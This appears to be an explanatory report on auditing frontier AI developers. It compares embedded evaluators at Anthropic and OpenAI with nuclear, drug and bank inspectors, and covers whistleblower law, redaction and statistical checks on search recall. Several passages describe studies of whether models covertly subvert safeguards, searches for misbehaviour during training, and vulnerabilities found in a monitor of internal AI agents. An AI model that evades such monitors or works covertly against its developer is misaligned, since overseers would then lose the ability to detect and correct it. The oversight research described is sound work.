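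The rule about unapproved employees is more worrying. If the assessor has to tell management first, an employee can't privately report a problem that management has hidden. An approved list may also leave out the people most likely to know about an omission. Von Arx said that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

Von Arx thought that only two of the four assessors were really allowed to talk to employees. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* cover models, evaluations, transcripts and safety documents, but don't mention staff interviews. Transluce can request more access, so it could ask for interviews, and it will report publicly what OpenAI approved or declined.

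*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Apollo could usefully publish how many employees it asked to interview, how many OpenAI approved, and how many attestations it refused. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December Apollo and OpenAI were also arguing in public about the scope of the assessment. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

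### Legal protection for staff who report

A company's own policy offers some protection. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns, and since April 2024 the company has run a telephone line for anonymous reports. The policy also recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and the California attorney general's office. A private auditor is not a government agency, so an employee who wants to talk to an auditor needs some other protection.

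California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The act doesn't protect a report to a private auditor, and it may not cover an engineer who maintains the job scheduler.

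Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. They may report inside the company or to a public authority, and the AI Office has had an online tool for such reports since November 2025. If someone suffers a disadvantage after reporting, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. People may go public only under certain conditions, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

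The directive also lets a company appoint an outsider to receive internal reports, and its preamble mentions auditors as one possibility. A developer could therefore make its AI auditor an official reporting channel, and staff who reported to the auditor would have the same protection as if they had reported to the company. Without such an appointment, the directive generally does not cover a private conversation with an auditor. It is uncertain how much the directive would help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

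The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 2027.

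| | Who has protection | To whom they may report | Does it cover a private auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators | No |
| EU directive (in force for the AI Act) | Employees, contractors, former staff, applicants | The company, public authorities; the public under certain conditions | Only if the company has appointed the auditor to receive reports |
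| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, internal investigators | No |

A legislature could close most of this gap by adding auditors hired by a developer to the list of people who may receive a protected report. This would be particularly useful in Illinois once audits become compulsory there. Until the law changes, the audit contract could prohibit retaliation against anyone who speaks to the auditor and let employees enforce that clause themselves. The auditor should also tell interviewees at the start which protections they don't have, even if some then say less.

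### Paying people who report

Rewards are meant to give employees an incentive to report, since protection from dismissal leaves them no better off and lawsuits over retaliation can take years. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying people who report AI chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines.

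Dyck and colleagues found some evidence that financial rewards lead more employees to report fraud. In health care, where many frauds are against the government, employees can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

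Rewards based on fines would work poorly under SB 53. Even with the maximum fine of $1 million, a reward of 10 to 30 per cent would be only $100,000 to $300,000, which is not much for an employee who might lose millions of dollars in shares. European fines could be far larger. At the same rates, a fine of €600 million would produce a reward of at least €60 million, but the EU's whistleblower directive doesn't provide for rewards.

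A large reward might lead an employee to wait for a violation to become more serious, or to go to a regulator about something a manager could have fixed that day. The SEC's scheme reduces the risk of unnecessary reports to the regulator by letting people report internally first. If they then come to the SEC within 120 days, it treats their tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. Regulators would also need staff to sort real tips from weak ones, and the AI Office has few to spare.

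Much of the conduct that an auditor needs to know about isn't illegal, so there may be no fine to share with the person who reports it. In a voluntary audit, for example, withholding the 18 evaluations might only breach a contract. A developer could instead deposit money with a neutral body at the start of the audit, and the body could pay a fixed sum to anyone who identified a relevant item missing from the index. The body would need to refuse claims from the people who maintain the index, because they could otherwise leave out an entry and collect the reward for reporting it.

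## Inspectors and embedded evaluators

A tip from an employee can tell an auditor where to look, but if the auditor can only send requests, the developer's staff still do the searching. Inspection is the power to look around without first requesting a specific document. An inspector can browse folders, watch people work, and decide what matters after seeing it.

Suppose the developer in the invented case gives an auditor an account on its evaluation dashboard. The page lists 382 evaluations, the same number as in the disclosure. The auditor notices a filter that hides runs tagged "misconfigured" and switches it off, and the list grows to 400. The auditor has found the other 18 without knowing about the tag beforehand or guessing what the engineers called their sabotage tests.

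An inspector sees only what its account permits, though. If the developer had blocked the account from those 18 runs, the page would still show 382, with no filter to switch off and no error message. A simple check is to ask an engineer to open the same page, then compare the two totals.

### Nuclear inspections before and after 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to judge whether a country's declarations about its nuclear material are correct and complete, much as an AI auditor does with a developer's disclosure. Under agreements that date from the early 1970s, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, compare it with the country's accounts, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits. For two decades, they mostly inspected the sites that countries had declared. Like vouching in a financial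 audit, this method starts from a list written by the party being checked.

Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha without finding a serious problem. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers in Iraq, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that Iraq had never declared. That September, Iraqi forces held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give back documents they had found on the weapons programme.

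In 1992 North Korea declared it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors took samples, and their analysis suggested it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had found good evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but they couldn't find out what was missing.

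In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes two hours'. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths and test the cloths for tiny particles. A country may cover sensitive equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect commercial secrets, but it must still let them resolve the question that prompted the visit.

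In 2003, Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building before it agreed. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium that didn't match Iran's declarations. But an exile group had publicised Iran's secret enrichment work the year before, so the inspectors hadn't discovered it on their own. Broad access seems to work best when someone else has already suggested where to look.

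The IAEA also limits its conclusions to what its inspectors could look for. For countries with only the older kind of agreement, it concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It can extend this conclusion to all nuclear material in a country only if the Additional Protocol is in force there and the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. An AI auditor could likewise state whether its conclusions cover only the evaluations it received or all the evaluations the developer ran.

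### Drug factories and their internal audits

The FDA, the American drug regulator, also sends inspectors into the factories that make medicines. They show their credentials, hand over a written notice, and can then examine equipment, materials and most production records. Their legal authority doesn't cover some information, such as prices and most financial data. Since 2012, drugs from a factory that delays, limits or refuses an inspection have legally counted as adulterated, so the company can't sell them in the United States.

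In January 2014, FDA inspectors visited the drug company Ranbaxy's factory in Toansa, India. They found that when materials failed a quality test, staff had retested them until they got an acceptable result, and hadn't reported or investigated the failures. The FDA then barred the factory from supplying the American market. An auditor that received only the final results would have seen a series of passes, just as the auditor in the invented case saw 382 satisfactory evaluations.

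Surprise matters more for inspections than for document requests, because staff can clean up a laboratory in a weekend. For years the FDA usually told foreign factories about inspections well in advance but gave most American ones no notice. In May 2025 it announced that it would make more surprise visits abroad. An auditor based permanently at an AI developer can open logs without notice, although the developer can record which ones it opens.

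Under a long-standing policy, FDA inspectors don't normally read the reports of a drug company's internal quality audits. The agency wants companies to examine themselves frankly and fears that they would write blander reports if inspectors read them. Inspectors can still ask the company to certify in writing that it carried out the audits and fixed the problems. The policy has exceptions, including lawsuits and investigations into a particular suspected problem.

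With this exemption, an inspector may spend days looking for a fault that the company has already described in its own files. The FDA ended a similar exemption for medical devices in rules that took effect in February 2026, so its inspectors may now ask device makers for their internal audits.

AI auditors have a stronger case for reading internal reviews than drug inspectors do. A drug company's frank report could lead to a ban, while most AI auditors can't punish anyone. A developer that still fears publication can let the auditor read a review without quoting it. Anthropic did roughly this in 2025, when it gave METR a critical review written by Anthropic staff.

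### Examiners with a desk at the bank

American bank regulators keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks year-round. The examiners can see the bank's books and records and question its staff. A bank can also give its regulator privileged legal documents without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else, which removes one common reason for refusing to share them. AI developers don't have this protection when they show legal advice to a private auditor.

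Even so, examiners can miss a lot. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives (contracts that pay out depending on whether borrowers default) held by its Chief Investment Office. One of its regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of routine reports and had answered questions with unhelpful totals. The regulator had also failed to follow up on warning signs. The examiners could have looked at the portfolio directly, but they relied heavily on what the bank sent them.

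People who spend years inside a company they oversee may also start to see things as the company does, which economists call regulatory capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Staff told him that supervisors deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up. One said that capture had set in within three weeks. These were the impressions of people looking back on a failure, so they don't show how common the problem was.

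Larger studies have had more mixed results. In 2014, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared federal and state examiners, who take turns inspecting many smaller American banks. Federal examiners downgraded the banks' ratings almost twice as often, so it clearly mattered who did the inspecting, but the study found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. In 2020, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the largest banks in each Fed district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that ranked lower in other districts. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans, without growing more slowly. All three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in that result, though their method was sensible.

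Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Fed concluded in its own review that supervisors hadn't pressed hard enough.

### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had bank examiners in mind when he proposed embedded evaluators for AI. His essay, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,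 also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

One argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside a company long before release. The risk also depends on things an outsider can't test through an interface, such as whether monitors cover every internal use of the model. Apollo argues that final tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development.

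A promise of "employee-like" access could mean many things, because employees don't all have the same access. An engineer on the training team may see every checkpoint, while someone on the policy team sees none. To make the promise useful, the developer would have to name a specific job and give the evaluator the same permissions.

Anthropic came fairly close to this in October, when it began giving a team of six from METR nearly the same use of its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Matching a risk team's access is a much clearer standard than "employee-like" access, although a risk team might not know about everything. Anthropic also gave the evaluators work computers and desks, and can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal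 AI Tools* (2026). It can't veto the risk analysis itself.

Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. It said they need expertise, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, and independence, meaning that they don't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

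A third promise is much weaker. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge does not specify how much they should see, so a developer could keep it by hiring an auditor to read a folder of documents.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed work inside a developer began before any of these pledges. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. METR held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use.

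Some of this evidence would have been hard for an outsider to request. METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, and learned when each model had become available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can speed up research inside the company for months before the public hears about it. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

It still wasn't a full inspection. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without using the unreleased models itself, which it hadn't asked to do. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Readers know this only because METR reported it. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on the question, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but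 the episode shows that the company could change the scope after the work had begun.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main calculation from benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. One explanation is that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

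Headlines leave out most of this uncertainty. For example, AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

METR also tried to work out what was causing the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't responsible. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. The models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life".

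Talking to staff helped METR judge which numbers to trust. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Taken alone, that figure could badly mislead an outsider, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas. But an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and may produce nothing useful.

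### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It gave each of its four assessors a separate subject, and their terms differ so much that each assessor's access is best judged individually.

| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI agreed to or proposed | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems | Two reports |
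| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers who use Goodfire's own tools to analyse models | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a further test of its monitors | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Subject to METR's agreement with OpenAI |
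| Transluce | Models, evaluations and safety documents | Specified material, with a right to ask for more | What OpenAI approved or declined, as well as findings |

METR's role is the closest to inspection. It covers one selected reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Within that run, METR is to set its own priorities, search for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and change its approach as it learns more. It can therefore look for things it couldn't have named in advance, but only within the scope it has agreed with OpenAI, which would exclude a problem in a smaller run.

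Earlier work inside OpenAI suggests this kind of searching is worthwhile. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live system, but METR hasn't verified this.

Goodfire's role looks more like that of a specialist contractor, a comparison Mowshowitz makes. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion; Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a company's researchers and the public need different things from an assessment.

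Altman's pledge was broader than any of these agreements. Transluce has said that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack, and Apollo's conversations with staff are restricted. According to NPR, Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was offering "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Even if that is true, an assessor can have deep access to a few systems and know nothing about the rest.

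Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but should also be clear that it falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord is worded more vaguely than the pledge, so OpenAI has probably fulfilled it.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained publicly that OpenAI interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal reported on 5 December that OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation.

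The dispute matters because of what Apollo set out to assess. OpenAI's announcement lists four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

With access to one part of one model's training, Apollo could examine some of the first claim and very little of the others. The third claim is especially hard to check because it says that something has never happened, so the auditor needs records of all the occasions when it could have happened, or a fair sample of them. Suppose OpenAI's staff use 20 models internally and the auditor receives complete logs for one. If the auditor finds no subversion in those logs, it still can't say much about the other 19 models.

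The announcement is consistent with both readings. OpenAI promised Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data and evaluation results for the first of two stages, but the published passage doesn't specify who chooses them. OpenAI may have meant the first stage to be narrow from the beginning, while Apollo may have assumed that the list of claims determined its access. An outsider can't tell which reading is correct without seeing the agreement. A better contract would list the records the auditor needs to test each claim and require both sides to publish any later changes.

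Researchers at Nightingale said that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion. In that case Apollo should say so. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the pilot, warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The public disagreement at least shows that Apollo was willing to criticise its host while its staff were still working there.

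### Finding evidence and being free to report it

An inspector with extensive access may be able to tell the public almost nothing about what they find. The law keeps most bank examiners' findings confidential, for example. This makes banks more willing to be frank with examiners, but it also means that outsiders often can't tell how well an examiner did until a bank has failed.

| Inspector | What happens if the host refuses access | What the public usually learns |
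|---|---|---|
| IAEA, under the Additional Protocol | The agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council | A yearly statement of conclusions; few details |
| FDA, at drug factories | The company can't legally sell the drugs in the United States | Warning letters and many inspection findings, without trade secrets |
| US bank examiners | The bank faces legal penalties | Formal orders and fines, but few ordinary findings |
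| METR at Anthropic | METR can report the limit | METR's conclusions, without most of the key evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo can report the limit | Two planned reports, subject to redaction |

METR couldn't publicly describe most of what it found persuasive at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but couldn't describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's explanation is that these details could help its competitors go faster. This is plausible, and it is awkward for critics because anyone who worries about the pace of AI research also has reason not to want the details published.

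But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore lose the chance to hear from an expert who disagrees with METR's reading, a greater loss than if the redactions hid only a clear figure such as "2.1 times".

Ajeya Cotra relied on METR's public findings to conclude that Anthropic had already met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Other people can check that reasoning, which they couldn't do if METR had published only a verdict. This is a reason to publish as much of the underlying evidence as security allows, even when a trusted auditor has seen all of it.

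Redactions do less damage when the auditor can disclose them. METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research calls its version of these rights "meta-transparency". OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

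In the invented case, suppose an embedded evaluator finds E-217 and the developer redacts every detail of it. Without the right to disclose the redaction, the evaluator might have to publish a report that discusses only the other evaluations. The right to disclose it would let the evaluator write that its main conclusion depends on evidence the developer removed. Readers still wouldn't learn that the model had crossed the danger threshold, but they would have a good reason to ask what the missing evidence showed.

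An auditor could also negotiate the right to say whether the redacted evidence is more or less worrying than the published evidence. Such a statement would give away no trade secret, and it would prevent a developer from improving its image by redacting mainly the unfavorable evidence. If the developer objects that even this reveals too much about a single test, the auditor could make one statement covering all the redactions.

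The rule against hiding unfavourable findings is hard to enforce on its own, because a passage can be both embarrassing and confidential. A neutral referee could read disputed passages, as judges do with privileged documents. A cheaper option is to follow the model of drug inspections, where the FDA removes trade secrets before it publishes an inspection report. The company can argue for a deletion but doesn't make the final decision.

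### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all. Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its assessment, and the case has four main parts:

- **Independence.** METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw.
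- **Staff.** METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding back to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders invest in Anthropic, while admitting that there is no proof the money was meant for METR all along.
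- **Authority.** Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

In its account of its funding, METR says it relies on donations, can't accept any made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies, and will disclose conflicts of interest that it can't remove. In its work at Anthropic, it disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict therefore reviewed this person's work. Disclosure lets readers judge a conflict but doesn't remove it. Senior American bank examiners, by comparison, must wait a year after leaving their posts before they can take a job at a bank they have overseen.

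Two and a half people working for eleven weeks amounts to about 1,100 hours. A company of 3,000 people would work about 1.3 million hours in that time, or 1,200 times as many. METR had enough time to study one well-defined question, as it did, but not to search the whole company for things it hadn't thought of. More evaluators would help, and so would software to search the records. But the 65 examiners at JPMorgan show that a large staff isn't enough if it waits for the company's reports.

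METR's findings count against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic. METR said that the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold, and it told readers that they were missing most of the best evidence. But METR may have been gentler than an auditor with no ties to Anthropic, and readers can't rule that out from its published work. It has admitted that its need for good relations with developers affected some of its decisions in an earlier report.

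Gyges is right that comparing METR to a bank supervisor makes a voluntary arrangement look stronger than it is. No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR or act on its findings. Unlike a bank examiner, though, METR can publish its conclusions while the company is still healthy. A developer can weaken that advantage by redacting those conclusions, or remove it by ending the next agreement.

Developers could address much of the criticism without a new law by making two changes. They could rotate evaluators from different organisations through the same work, since the comparison of federal and state bank examiners suggests that a second inspector may judge the same institution more harshly. They could also sign fixed-term agreements, perhaps for two years, that let the evaluator publish the reasons if the developer ends the agreement early.

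## Estimating what a search has missed

An auditor working inside a company can usually open far more files than it can read. Suppose the developer in the invented case gives the auditor a full copy of its staff chat, which contains 1,000,000 messages. At ten seconds a message and eight hours a day, one person would need nearly 350 working days to read them all. The auditor therefore searches the messages and reads only the results. It then needs to estimate how much relevant material the search has missed.

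### Recall, precision and elusion

Suppose the search returns 50,000 messages, and the auditor finds that 4,000 are relevant. Precision, the share of returned items that are relevant, is then 8 per cent. The auditor can measure precision easily because it has all 50,000 messages.

Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search has found. It is harder to measure because the auditor doesn't know how many relevant messages are among the 950,000 it set aside. Elusion is the share of those set-aside messages that are relevant, and the auditor can estimate it by reading a sample of them.

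Elusion can be low even when a search has missed much of the evidence. If 1,900 of the 950,000 messages the search did not return are relevant, elusion is only 0.2 per cent. But the search has found 4,000 of the 5,900 relevant messages, so recall is 68 per cent and the auditor has missed almost a third of them. When relevant messages are this rare, even a search that returned nothing would have an elusion of only 0.59 per cent.

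### Lawyers who thought they had found 75 per cent

The best-known measurement of recall comes from a lawsuit. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested IBM software that searched the full text of just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. Two lawyers for the defence wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They stopped only when they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents.

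The researchers then estimated recall for 40 of the requests. They took random samples of documents that the searches had not retrieved and asked the lawyers to judge them, without telling them where the documents came from. Recall averaged 20 per cent and ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 per cent.

Even the 20 per cent estimate of recall was a maximum, because the researchers sampled only the parts of the collection they expected to be rich in relevant documents. Any relevant documents elsewhere would have made recall lower. A sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large, because fewer than 2 per cent of the documents were relevant to most requests.

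The lawyers probably misjudged their searches because they saw only the results, most of which were useful (precision averaged 79 per cent). Blair and Maron blamed the low recall on the assumption that searchers can predict the exact words in the documents they want. An auditor who searches for "sabotage" when the engineers write "integrity suite" has the same problem. Having the lawyers run the searches themselves didn't clearly help. On five requests they averaged 15 per cent recall, compared with 11 per cent for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

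The study covered only one collection and one pair of lawyers, and modern software can search by meaning as well as by exact words. The study is still a good reason not to accept an auditor's impression that it has found nearly everything.

### Machine-assisted review

Many lawyers now use software that learns from their decisions to find relevant documents. A lawyer marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software ranks the rest by likely relevance. The lawyer then marks more documents near the top of the list, the software updates its ranking, and the process repeats until few new relevant documents appear.

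In 2011 Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, compared this method with people reading every document. They used results for five requests from a research competition run by a US government institute. The machine-assisted searches averaged 77 per cent recall and 85 per cent precision, while the human readers averaged 59 and 32 per cent. People using the software read only about 2 per cent of the documents. The machine-assisted results were among the best in the competition, and most came from a team Cormack had led, so an ordinary user might do worse.

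Human readers also disagree about what is relevant. In 2010 Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two teams re-review 5,000 documents from a finished legal case. Each team picked out only about half of the documents that the original lawyers had considered relevant. A recall figure therefore depends on whose judgement it uses. An AI auditor should write down what counts as relevant before starting, and have two people judge some of the same messages to see how often they agree.

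### An elusion test

To estimate what its search of the staff chat has missed, the auditor draws 1,500 messages at random from the 950,000 it set aside. It reads them all and finds 3 relevant ones. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Elusion is about 3/1,500, or 0.2 per cent.
2. If the whole set-aside pile has the same rate, it contains about 0.002 × 950,000 = 1,900 relevant messages.
3. Recall is about 4,000 / (4,000 + 1,900), or 68 per cent.

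Three is a small number, though, and another sample might have contained one relevant message or six. A standard calculation of the 95 per cent range gives much wider limits:

| | Elusion | Relevant messages missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest missed | 0.04% | about 390 | 91% |
| Best estimate | 0.2% | 1,900 | 68% |
| Most missed | 0.58% | about 5,500 | 42% |

The auditor should report the range as well as the estimate, because a search that found 91 per cent of the evidence would support much stronger conclusions than one that found 42 per cent.

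Even finding no relevant messages in the sample wouldn't show that the auditor had missed none. If the true elusion were 0.2 per cent, the chance of drawing 1,500 messages with no relevant ones would be 0.998 to the power of 1,500, or about 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the auditor therefore can't rule out having missed about 1,900 relevant messages, and recall could still be as low as 68 per cent. To lower that limit to 100 missed messages, the auditor would have to read about 28,000 messages and find no relevant ones.

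An elusion test, like a sample from a job log, is unlikely to find a single item. If the search missed the only message that describes how the model crossed the danger threshold in E-217, a sample of 1,500 has about a 0.16 per cent chance of including it.

A search is more likely to find a decisive fact if several people wrote about it. If five messages mention the crossing and the search has a 68 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of missing all five is about 0.3 per cent. But this assumes that the search finds or misses each message independently. If all five messages use the same nickname for the test and the auditor doesn't know it, the search will probably miss them all.

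An auditor can also spoil the test by reading the sample carelessly. A reader who knows that every message comes from the rejected pile may skim, so it makes sense to mix in some messages that the search returned. Blair and Maron similarly hid the source of their samples. If the reader recognises only half of the relevant messages, the 3 found in the sample should have been about 6, and the search missed about 3,800 relevant messages instead of 1,900.

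The 3 messages may also contain words that the auditor hadn't thought to search for. It should add those words, run the search again, and draw a new sample to estimate what the improved search has missed. The auditor can't reuse the old sample, because it has just changed the search to catch the relevant messages in that sample.

### Comparing two independent searches

Another method is to have two teams search the same material separately. Suppose one team finds 80 relevant items and the other finds 60, with 40 in common. The first team found 40 of the second team's 60 items, or two-thirds. If it is equally good at finding everything else, its 80 items are two-thirds of the total, so there are 120 relevant items. Together the teams have found 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 of them, which leaves about 20 that neither has found.

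Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of a second catch have marks. The estimate from these numbers is also approximate, with a 95 per cent range of very roughly 105 to 134 items in all, or 5 to 34 not yet found.

The method works only if each team is equally likely to find an item whether or not the other team found it. In practice, some items are easy for everyone to find. Suppose the 120 items include 60 obvious ones, which each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 60 subtle ones, which each has a 20 per cent chance of finding. On average, each team will find 66 items, with 51 in common. The formula gives a total of 66 × 66 / 51, or about 85, which suggests that only about 4 items are unseen, when the true number is 39.

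Two searches by the same AI model could easily have this problem, because the model may overlook the same things each time. Two different models, or a person and a model, would probably make a better pair. The teams also shouldn't divide up the work. If one searches email and the other searches chat, they will find few of the same items and the estimate will be far too high.

When both teams search the same curated folder, the method cannot detect anything the developer left out of it. If the developer has 300 relevant items and puts 120 of them in the folder, two careful teams might correctly estimate that the folder holds 120, but their results would contain no sign of the other 180. A third team searching the same folder would make the estimate more precise, but it would still omit those 180 items.

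An elusion test has the same limit, since no sample can include a message from a system the auditor was never shown. If the head of evaluations discussed E-217 in a private channel, and the developer left that channel out of the 1,000,000 messages, the auditor could read every message and still not find the discussion. To look for such a channel, the auditor needs a list of systems and custodians. It should also say in its report which collection its recall figure refers to.

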